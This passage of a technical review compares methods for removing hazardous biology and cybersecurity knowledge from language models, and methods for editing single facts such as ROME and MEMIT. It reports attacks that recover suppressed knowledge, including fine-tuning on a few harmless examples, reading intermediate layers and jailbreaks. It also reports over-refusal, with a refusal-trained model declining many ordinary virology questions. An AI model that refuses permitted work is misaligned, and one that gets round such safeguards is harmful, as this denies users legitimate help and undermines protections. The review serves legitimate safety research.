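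Diamant and colleagues also tried to recover the hazardous answers with several attacks, and RMU resisted them well. The most successful attack raised RMU's biology score on Zephyr-7B from 31.7% to 36.4%. On Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad initially scored 27.4%, almost as good as RMU, but its score rose to 62.5% under attack.

Running the boundary questions through the filters would be easy and very informative. Thaker and colleagues' filter would probably block many of them, since it refuses whatever seems too advanced for a general college exam. ICCU measures how similar a question is to hazardous ones, and the boundary questions were designed to be similar. Its second check might let some of them through, but a low refusal rate on MMLU can't show how many.

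### Reaching chance by breaking the model

A damaged model can also score about 25% in any subject by answering every question with the same letter.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, UUE, with several others that change the weights. UUE inserts small adjustable modules into the middle layers of the model. It finds directions in which the activations on retained text stay close to zero, known as the null space, and restricts its changes to those directions so that they have little effect on retained material.

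These are their results on Zephyr-7B. The MMLU scores emphasize subjects related to biology and cybersecurity. ME+GD trains the model towards uniform guesses on the forget set and trains it normally on the retain set. UUE-L is a smaller version of UUE.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
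| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| ME+GD | 26.4 | 27.3 | 32.2 |
| NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and ME+GD have the best WMDP scores and the worst MMLU scores. Gradient ascent left the model at chance on everything, so its perfect forgetting is useless. UUE-L balances the two better, but the model still lost about a third of its above-chance performance on MMLU.

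UUE's lead over RMU is less certain, because RMU's results depend heavily on who ran it and on which model:

| Source | Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 64.2 → 29.7 | 58.9 → 57.5 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 65.9 → 31.7 | 58.7 → 57.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, UUE | Zephyr-7B | 64.5 → 40.9 | 60.8 → 42.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, DRAGON | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 → 66.8 | 68.0 → 59.9 |
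| Diamant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 69.1 → 25.0 | 60.1 → 40.2 |
| *ICCU* | Llama-3-8B | 69.7 → 29.3 | 60.6 → 26.4 |

Diamant and colleagues used the Zephyr-7B weights that RMU's creators had released, which suppress more biology knowledge than UUE does. RMU's low MMLU score in the UUE comparison may partly reflect the choice of subjects, since its average on the four related subjects in Thaker and colleagues' table was also only 45.8. The choice of subjects does not explain RMU's weaker forgetting in that comparison, which probably comes from different settings.

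On the Llama models, RMU either removed little of the hazardous biology knowledge or seriously damaged the model's other abilities, so a new filter can easily beat it there. Only the comparisons on Zephyr-7B test a filter against RMU at its best. ECO and DRAGON also beat RMU on Zephyr-7B, at least when users can reach the model only through an interface.

The UUE comparison included no prompts or filters. It also left out IDK fine-tuning and DPO, on the grounds that they need questions and answers and the WMDP forget set consists of plain documents. To use these methods, a developer could have a language model write suitable questions, as Liu and colleagues did to tune ECO.

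## Refusal training against unlearning of hazardous knowledge

Chatbot developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a specialized method for removing hazardous knowledge should offer something that refusal training doesn't. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki, Wei and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton, compares refusal training with RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B. Refusal training requires questions, but WMDP provides only documents for training, so the researchers had a language model write the questions.

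### Building the refusal baseline

Łucki and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the WMDP documents and asked it to write four-option questions that a knowledgeable person could answer without seeing the text. They collected about 10,000 questions from each of four sets of documents: hazardous biology, harmless biology, hazardous cybersecurity and harmless cybersecurity. GPT-4 also wrote 80 short refusals, which the researchers checked for variety.

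They trained the model with DPO. For a hazardous question, the preferred answer was one of the 80 refusals and the rejected answer was the correct option. For a harmless question, they swapped the two so the model would learn to keep answering. Half of the training mix was hazardous questions, a quarter was harmless questions, and a quarter was general conversations from a public collection.

The model learned to refuse only on the topics that RMU and NPO targeted. NPO also used the same hazardous questions, training the model to suppress the correct options.

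An early model trained only on questions in the chatbot's conversation format scored 28.7% on hazardous biology questions in that format but 46.8% without it. Łucki and colleagues therefore used the format for a random half of the training examples.

The comparison was still somewhat unfair. It favored DPO and NPO in that the generated questions had the same layout as the test, so training lowered the probability of the correct letter in the format being tested, while RMU trained only on documents. It favored RMU in that Łucki and colleagues made only a limited search for good DPO and NPO settings, but used the RMU model that its creators had tuned and released.

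### Results under ordinary questioning

Łucki and colleagues scored each question by taking whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, even if it would otherwise have refused to answer. Refusing therefore didn't count as forgetting. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
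| MMLU, after biology training | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.6 | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| MMLU, after cybersecurity training | 58.1 | 57.1 | 55.2 | 55.0 |

In biology, refusal training suppressed the answers as well as the specialized methods did. Its two-point lead over RMU could easily be due to chance. But it lowered MMLU accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 6.0 for NPO and 1.0 for RMU.

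RMU did even better in cybersecurity, where it lowered accuracy 85% of the way to chance, compared with 52% for refusal training and 56% for NPO. Both of those methods again lost more on MMLU than RMU did. RMU also used a single model that had unlearned both subjects, while the other two methods used a separate model for each.

However, the overall MMLU score understates the damage RMU does to neighboring knowledge, which Diamant and colleagues measured. Łucki and colleagues didn't report virology scores separately, so their results don't show whether refusal training preserved knowledge of virology.

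Refusal training had side effects of its own. The model trained to refuse biology questions scored only 28.6% on WMDP chemistry, although its training included no chemistry dataset. The NPO model scored 37.0%, and the original Zephyr-7B scored about 46% in the RMU paper's earlier tests. Refusal training had apparently taught the model to avoid the correct answer letter on dangerous-looking science questions in general.

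### After ten harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the hazardous knowledge from all three models. Training on 10 harmless examples raised biology accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for refusal training. This restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 66% of that lost to NPO and 80% of that lost to refusal training. Ten harmless examples can't have taught the models hundreds of answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. After training on 1,000 harmless examples, all three models returned to their original accuracy.

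RMU was therefore no more robust than refusal training here, and was the easiest of the three to undo. Most of the other biology tests also recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one. The exception was reading answers from the models' intermediate layers, which reached 31.8% accuracy with RMU and 48.2% with the refusal-trained model.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training. This seems right for RMU but too strong for NPO. NPO held up better than refusal training under all five of their main attacks on biology, though not under every variation of those attacks, and they themselves write that it "shows signs of deep unlearning".

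It is hard to tell how much of NPO's lead comes from the method. Łucki and colleagues trained NPO at ten times the learning rate they used for refusal training, and for three passes over the data instead of two. The models also lost different amounts on MMLU, and a gentler NPO run that lost only one point, as RMU did, might have been just as easy to reverse. This damage can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal-trained model lost more than the NPO model and still recovered faster. But NPO's lead over refusal training mostly disappeared in cybersecurity.

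The harmless examples also differed, with RMU trained on passages of text and the other two models on multiple-choice questions. A cleaner experiment would first blend each model's weights with the original model's until all three had the same MMLU score, then give them identical examples.

### Fine-tuning on random wrong answers

Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of removal that applies to any of these methods. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the fact only if

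I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who examined the weights after unlearning would then have no better than even odds of telling which year the model had originally learned. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger relied on their retraining test. They retrained each unlearned model on four groups of 157 questions and tested it on a fifth group. One set of questions asked for the years of major twentieth-century events, where knowing one year usually doesn't help much in guessing another.

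One paper compared RMU and gradient difference with a simple baseline on Llama-3-8B. The baseline turns each wrong answer option into a sentence and applies ordinary fine-tuning to the model on those sentences. For a question about when the World Health Organization was founded, the model would train on several sentences that each gave a different wrong year. Unlike NPO, the baseline never directly lowers the probability of the true answer.

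The baseline hid the facts less well than the specialized methods when each method was limited to a 5% loss of accuracy on retained material. This difference hardly mattered after retraining. For facts from the original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, meaning that the retrained unlearned model scored at least 88% as high as the original model given the same retraining.

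Recovery rates somewhat overstate how much knowledge survives unlearning, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. A model with no knowledge left would still have a rate of 42%, but 88% is far above that, so most of the knowledge survived.

Stronger unlearning can ruin a model without removing the targeted knowledge. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge about historical dates.

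The results were very different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed below 35%, close to the lowest possible value, for both gradient difference and random wrong answers, but it was high for RMU. So the simple baseline clearly beat RMU on these facts. This is only one dataset, but the result fits Chew and colleagues' finding that invented facts are easier to suppress than real ones.

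Deeb and Roger didn't test refusal training or NPO. They also point out that failing to recover the facts wouldn't prove they had been removed, since a method might hide each fact in a different place.

### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closer to making hazardous knowledge truly absent by removing hazardous biology from the data before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text.

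A language model extracted technical terms from the WMDP biology papers. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a more careful version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models lost no measurable general ability.

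The filtered models were much harder to tamper with than the unlearned ones. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, they resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text. Łucki and colleagues found the same weakness with their 10 harmless examples.

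The experiment also makes a WMDP score near 25% harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had never learned any hazardous biology could use clues like this and score well above 25%. The scores of 28% to 30% for RMU, NPO and refusal training may therefore show that these methods disrupt how a model handles such questions, including its use of these clues.

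Some questions can be answered from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other language models had guessed correctly this way, leaving 868 of 1,273. Models with circuit breaking still scored lower on these than models trained on filtered data. But when they measured the probability a model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives, the filtered models scored lower, at about chance.

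A model that lacks hazardous knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions about hazardous biology. Models with circuit breaking mostly couldn't, so suppression can block the use of information as well as its recall. Combining filtering and circuit breaking protected against more attacks than either alone, but no combination withstood further training and a helpful document together. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the filtered models' ability to use documents they are given. If the model is behind an interface, a company could give trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents and withhold it from everyone else.

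They also tried adding false versions of the biology papers to the training data, a more elaborate form of training on random wrong answers. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often increased the models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the test.

The size of filtering's advantage over RMU depends on how the filtering is done. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, either by discarding whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases in them. On the largest model, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens of medical text after hiding words and phrases as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after discarding documents.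 RMU also lost robustness faster than filtering as the models grew, which is a bad sign for its use on today's far larger models.

A developer can't filter the training data of a model that already exists, so filtering isn't a direct substitute for the other methods. Its results are still a standard for successful removal, and both RMU and refusal training fall far short of it.

### Refusal and RMU on newer models

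Łucki and colleagues tested only Zephyr-7B. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) repeated the comparison on five newer models with up to 14 billion weights, assuming that users can reach the model only through an interface. They included plain refusal fine-tuning, which trains on refusals but, unlike DPO, does not directly lower the probability of the true answer. They tuned each method's main setting and averaged the results of three runs.

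The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, then on a selection of MMLU subjects, for the four largest models.

| Model | Original | Refusal fine-tuning | DPO with refusals | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 / 75.8 | 1.8 / 42.1 | 54.8 / 66.9 | 33.5 / 69.0 | 55.6 / 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 71.9 | 5.8 / 42.4 | 59.7 / 65.0 | 37.0 / 51.6 | 54.7 / 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 / 79.7 | 1.9 / 47.9 | 37.5 / 44.9 | 22.9 / 72.7 | 44.8 / 50.3 |
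| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 / 73.2 | 7.5 / 59.5 | 57.2 / 76.0 | 29.7 / 52.0 | 18.7 / 16.8 |

Refusal-trained models score far below 25% because Lee and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. This also explains at least part of their low MMLU scores. The refusal-trained Qwen2.5-14B declined 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, many of which it may well have been able to answer.

On the Qwen models, RMU struck a much better balance than refusal fine-tuning between suppressing hazardous knowledge and keeping other capabilities. On Phi-4, refusal fine-tuning did better than RMU on both. DPO suppressed much less hazardous knowledge than it had in Łucki and colleagues' experiments, so results for "refusal training" depend heavily on which version researchers use and how they tune it.

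Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy lost and the share of virology accuracy kept. RMU scored higher than refusal fine-tuning on all three Qwen models but lower on Phi-4 and slightly lower on Llama. The score favors refusals, since a model can lose all its hazardous accuracy by refusing but not by guessing. On Qwen2.5-14B, a model that guessed on every hazardous question and kept all its virology accuracy could reach only 0.81. RMU still scored 0.688 there, against 0.421 for refusal fine-tuning. The refusal score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.353, so a single run is weak evidence of how well refusal fine-tuning works.

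Lee and colleagues then removed the answer options and had Qwen2.5-14B write its own answers. One language model judged whether each answer was correct, and three others checked the hazardous answers for details someone could act on, such as quantities or materials. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: usable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
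|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Refusal fine-tuning and RMU tied at 0.76 on the combined score. RMU answered nearly every hazardous question incorrectly, but some of the wrong answers still contained usable detail. Refusal fine-tuning produced much less usable detail but declined almost half of the virology questions. For a public chatbot, refusals seem preferable on the hazardous questions, because a wrong answer about a dangerous procedure can be partly correct.

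This test somewhat favors refusal fine-tuning, because Lee and colleagues retrained the refusal model for written answers but reused the RMU and NPO models from the multiple-choice test. They also ran each method only once.

The last row shows Lee and colleagues' own method, which is almost the opposite of filtering. They mark hazardous sentences in the training text with a special token, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them otherwise. Only the company can insert the token. The method had the best combined score on every model they tried, but it deliberately leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it offers no protection if someone obtains the weights.

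Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the dangerous answers. They varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

Rathi and Radford seem to have found the reverse. After the same refusal training, their model that had never seen medical words refused health questions twice as often as an ordinary model, without refusing more unrelated requests. They think this model only had to learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

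Both findings can be true, because separating medicine from everything else is easier than separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. Knowing nothing about a subject may therefore help a model refuse all of it, but the model may need some knowledge to refuse only part of it.

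### Forgetting everything outside one subject

All these methods depend on examples of what the model should refuse or forget, and an attacker can phrase a request in a way that the examples didn't cover. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues instead specify what the model should keep, such as medical knowledge, and make it forget everything else. The loss is

L = λ · E_self[ log p(x) ] + (1 − λ) · E_retain[ −log p(x) ]

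The first term is an average over text the model generates, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. Minimizing this term makes the model less certain about anything it would normally write, until every next token is about equally likely. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the material to keep, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Sasaki and colleagues compared this with DPO refusal training and with gradient ascent on 40,000 listed harmful examples. All the methods also trained on medical instructions. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks (harmful requests reworded to get around a model's safety training) that produced a harmful answer.

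| Model | Original | Medical training only | Refusal training | Listed examples | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 48.6 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 60.3 | 3.5 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.2 | 39.2 | 20.8 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2 | 45.9 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 0.3 |

Unlearning the listed examples stopped all harmful answers to plainly worded requests, and refusal training stopped nearly all of them. Refusal training did better against jailbreaks than unlearning the listed examples on all four models, though only slightly on OLMo-2-1B. The unlearning method was basic, so these results are weak evidence about RMU or NPO.

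Exclusive Unlearning almost eliminated the harmful answers and kept medical performance close to that of ordinary medical fine-tuning. It also discards harmless abilities outside medicine, so it suits a hospital's medical chatbot but not a general one. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that it works under a stricter constraint than refusal training, and they don't claim that refusal training is worse overall. A fairer baseline for such a narrow product might be a filter that blocks everything except medical questions, but they didn't test one.

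### Is unlearning refusal by another route?

Exclusive Unlearning changes the model's weights, then checks whether its predictions are close to uniform. If they are, the system replies with a fixed sentence saying that it can't answer. Yang and colleagues also follow unlearning with refusal in their method, EUA, because unlearning alone may leave the model producing gibberish or made-up answers, while refusal alone leaves the knowledge in place for an attacker to find.

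Researchers disagree about which methods count as unlearning and which as refusal training. Yang and colleagues list DPO among the methods that try to delete knowledge, whereas Łucki and colleagues use it as their example of safety training, and Lee and colleagues also group it with refusal. When the preferred answers are refusals, DPO does some of both, because it teaches the model to refuse and lowers the probability of the true answer. The refusal baseline that matched RMU on biology was therefore partly an unlearning method.

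RMU doesn't train a model to refuse, but it behaves rather like a refusal without the refusal message. Łucki and colleagues found that it reacts strongly to particular keywords. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, its activations become noise for the rest of the prompt. Łucki and colleagues similarly object that ECO, which adds noise to questions that a classifier flags, is no different from a safety filter with a fixed refusal.

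Unlearning does differ from refusal training in some ways. RMU left much less of the answer readable in the model's intermediate layers than refusal training did, and NPO was harder to reverse in biology. To a user, a confident wrong answer is also very different from a refusal. But unlearning was originally meant to remove knowledge that refusal training only hides, and the evidence strongly suggests that RMU does not remove it.

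Deeb and Roger concede that making hazardous knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety, even if it stays in the weights. But they worry that researchers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach, because nobody can try every possible attack. RMU, for example, resisted several standard attacks until Łucki and colleagues adapted them to it.

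## Changing one fact by constrained fine-tuning or by locate-then-edit

The methods so far try to make a model lose its knowledge of a whole subject, while model editing tries to change a single fact. A well-known example is making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome while still placing the Louvre in Paris. Researchers often test editing methods on false facts like this one because a model is unlikely to have learned them already.

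A fact is written as a subject, a relation and an object, here "Eiffel Tower", "is in the city of" and "Paris". The edit changes the object to "Rome".

### Fine-tuning with a limit on the weights

The obvious way to change a fact is to train the model on a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome" until it gives that answer, but this can severely reduce its accuracy on other facts. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) changed 32 facts in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, by fine-tuning its last layer. The model gave the new answer for 82.5% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on all the other facts fell from 50.5% to 1.1%.

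Ideally, the training would also keep the model's error on the other facts below some limit, but checking thousands of facts at every step is expensive. Zhu and colleagues limited the movement of the weights instead:

minimize (1/m) Σ L(x; θ), subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

Here m is the number of training sentences that express the new facts, L(x; θ) is the model's error on sentence x, θ₀ is the original weights and θ is the new ones. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights. Defining this distance as the largest change in any single weight gave the most stable results, and it meant that no weight could move by more than δ from its original value. After each training step, the procedure resets any weight outside this limit to the nearest allowed value. If δ is 0.001 and a weight that started at 0.250 reaches 0.253, it goes back to 0.251.

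In one experiment on BERT's first layer, raising δ from 0.001 to 0.004 increased the share of edits that worked from 15.6% to 71.3%, but cut accuracy on the other facts from 27.8% to 17.7%. The model's accuracy before editing was 28.9%. The best result for the model in the earlier example, again from changing only the last layer, was 77.8% accuracy on the new facts and 43.4% on the rest. That is far better than fine-tuning without a limit, though the model still lost about a seventh of its accuracy on the other facts.

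### Tracing a fact through the model

ROME (rank-one model editing) starts by looking for where the model stores the fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing for this, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Paris", and the researchers save all its internal activations.
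2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but copy some of the saved activations back in. If "Paris" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the fact.

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already knew. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one.

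Each layer of the model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighboring layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability to 15.0%. The effect was strongest around the 17th of the model's 48 layers. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised the probability by only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

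### Writing the new fact into a layer

A feed-forward part contains two matrices. The first helps turn the current token's activations into a list of numbers called a key, k. The second, W, turns the key into another list called a value, v = Wk. According to Meng and colleagues, the key represents "Eiffel Tower" and the value carries the information the model has stored about it, including its city. An edit that changes the city must make W produce a different value for that key and roughly the same values for all others.

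The key comes from running the model on the tower's name with various random words in front and averaging the results. The value takes a short optimization. Gradient descent searches for a list of numbers that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the layer's normal output. A second term keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower. This step changes no weights. A formula then gives the new matrix directly:

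Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k_new)ᵀ

Λ = (v_new − W k_new) / ((C⁻¹ k_new)ᵀ k_new)

Ŵ is the matrix after the edit, k_new is the tower's key and v_new is the value that leads to "Rome". The term v_new − W k_new is the desired output minus the current one. C measures how strongly other keys lie along each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the keys already in the store among all matrices that give exactly v_new for k_new.

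In a small example, a key has two numbers and a value has one. Let W be (1, 1) and the tower's key (1, 1), so the current value is 2, and let the value for "Rome" be 7. Suppose other keys use the first number more than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k_new is (0.25, 1), Λ is 5 / 1.25 = 4, and the change to W is (1, 4). The new matrix, (2, 5), gives 2 + 5 = 7 as required, and most of the change is to the second weight, which other facts use less.

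After the edit, the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with "St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". For comparison, Meng and colleagues applied constrained fine-tuning to the attention part of a late layer. That model also placed the tower in Rome when prompted with the original wording, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described the tower as a symbol of France. This is a single example, and the fine-tuning didn't change the feed-forward weights, but the result shows that an edit can change a model's response to one wording without changing much else.

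### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can change thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) traces the main difference to the objective: ROME requires the layer to output exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts. That gives a formula for a whole batch:

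Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the differences between the desired and current values. C₀ is like ROME's C, but multiplied by a setting that controls how strongly to protect old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, which has six billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8, and each layer supplies a roughly equal part of the shift from Paris to Rome.

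Both formulas discourage changes that affect other keys but don't prevent them. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to preventing them by multiplying the change Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. Any edit then leaves the layer's output for those keys unchanged. If all the protected keys in the miniature example had zero as their second number, AlphaEdit would change only the second weight. Real keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit also treats barely used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

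### Two tests and one score

Most comparisons of these methods use two sets of questions. One, ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), contains questions about true facts, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Each question comes with a rewording and an unrelated question, and an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top prediction.

Accuracy on the unrelated questions is a weak test for damage. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly, and after editing with any of the methods Meng and colleagues tried, it answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. An edit that changes where the model places the Eiffel Tower is much more likely to change where it places the Louvre than the date it gives for an Australian strike.

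Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts. Each comes with two rewordings and ten questions about neighbors, which are other subjects with the same original answer. If the false fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the neighbors might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. An edit passes if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" for the tower, and "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome" for the neighbors. This standard is lenient because a model can pass on the tower by giving "Rome" a 2% chance and "Paris" 1%.

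The edit score is the harmonic mean of reliability (which these papers call efficacy), generalization and specificity:

S = 3 / (1/reliability + 1/generalization + 1/specificity)

Scores of 100, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 73 but an edit score of only 55. Scores of 95, 85 and 75 have an edit score of 84.

### Fine-tuning's defeat in the ROME paper

These are Meng and colleagues' results on CounterFact, with one edit at a time. Both kinds of fine-tuning changed only one layer.

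| Model and method | Score | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
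| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's answers about the neighbors as well as the subject. Constrained fine-tuning left most answers about the neighbors unchanged, but the model failed to give the new answer for about half of the rewordings. ROME did well on both neighbors and rewordings. Fifteen volunteers read text from the edited models and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than constrained fine-tuning's, but somewhat less fluent. On ZsRE, the gap between ROME and ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller (88.1 against 82.1 on rewordings).

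Meng and colleagues tuned the baselines, choosing the layer and the weight limit on a sample of 50 CounterFact records. But fine-tuning used only one sentence, while ROME also used random words placed before it, Wikipedia statistics and the position of the subject's name. The random words explain little of ROME's lead, since it still scored 86.1 without them. The Wikipedia statistics, which had no equivalent in fine-tuning, may matter more because they indicate which changes would disturb other facts.

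The ranking of methods can also change over a long series of edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the edit scores calculated from Fang and colleagues' figures are about 85 for AlphaEdit, 62 for fine-tuning, 60 for MEMIT and 58 for ROME.

### Better training data for ordinary fine-tuning

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, left the training algorithm alone and changed what it trained on. Their loss is

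−Σ log p(o | π)

where π is the start of a sentence ("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of") and o is the answer ("Rome"). The model therefore learns to predict only the answer, not the words before it. The sum covers the edits, 15 paraphrases of each edit and 20 other facts per edit that should stay as they are. The "paraphrases" are actually the original sentence with random words in front, much like ROME's. For 10,000 edits this makes 360,000 training sentences, and training GPT-J on them took about two hours on eight GPUs.

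The table shows their results for 10,000 simultaneous edits. The last three columns are for CounterFact. PMET is a later relative of MEMIT. Each row that starts with a plus sign adds one change to the row above.

| Method | ZsRE score | CounterFact score | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME | 2.6 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
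| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| PMET | 51.0 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer, in the MEMIT paper | 42.1 | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning on whole sentences | 44.8 | 52.8 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| + answer only | 58.3 | 54.3 | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| + paraphrases | 56.1 | 63.7 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| + unedited facts | 62.0 | 86.5 | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

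Fine-tuning with all three changes ties with MEMIT and PMET on CounterFact and beats both on ZsRE. Most of the gain on CounterFact comes from the added training data. Paraphrases raised generalization by 30 points, and unedited facts raised specificity by 34. Training only on the answer added little on CounterFact, and the ROME paper's fine-tuning baseline already used this method.

Meng and colleagues never intended ROME for thousands of edits, so its low scores in this table mean little. In the single-edit test on GPT-2 XL, ROME still scored higher than fine-tuning on CounterFact (89.2 against 83.1), but fine-tuning scored higher on ZsRE (51.4 against 47.9). For that test, Gangadhar and Stratos replaced the random unedited facts with the 15 most similar ones they could find.

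### Did the added facts resemble the test?

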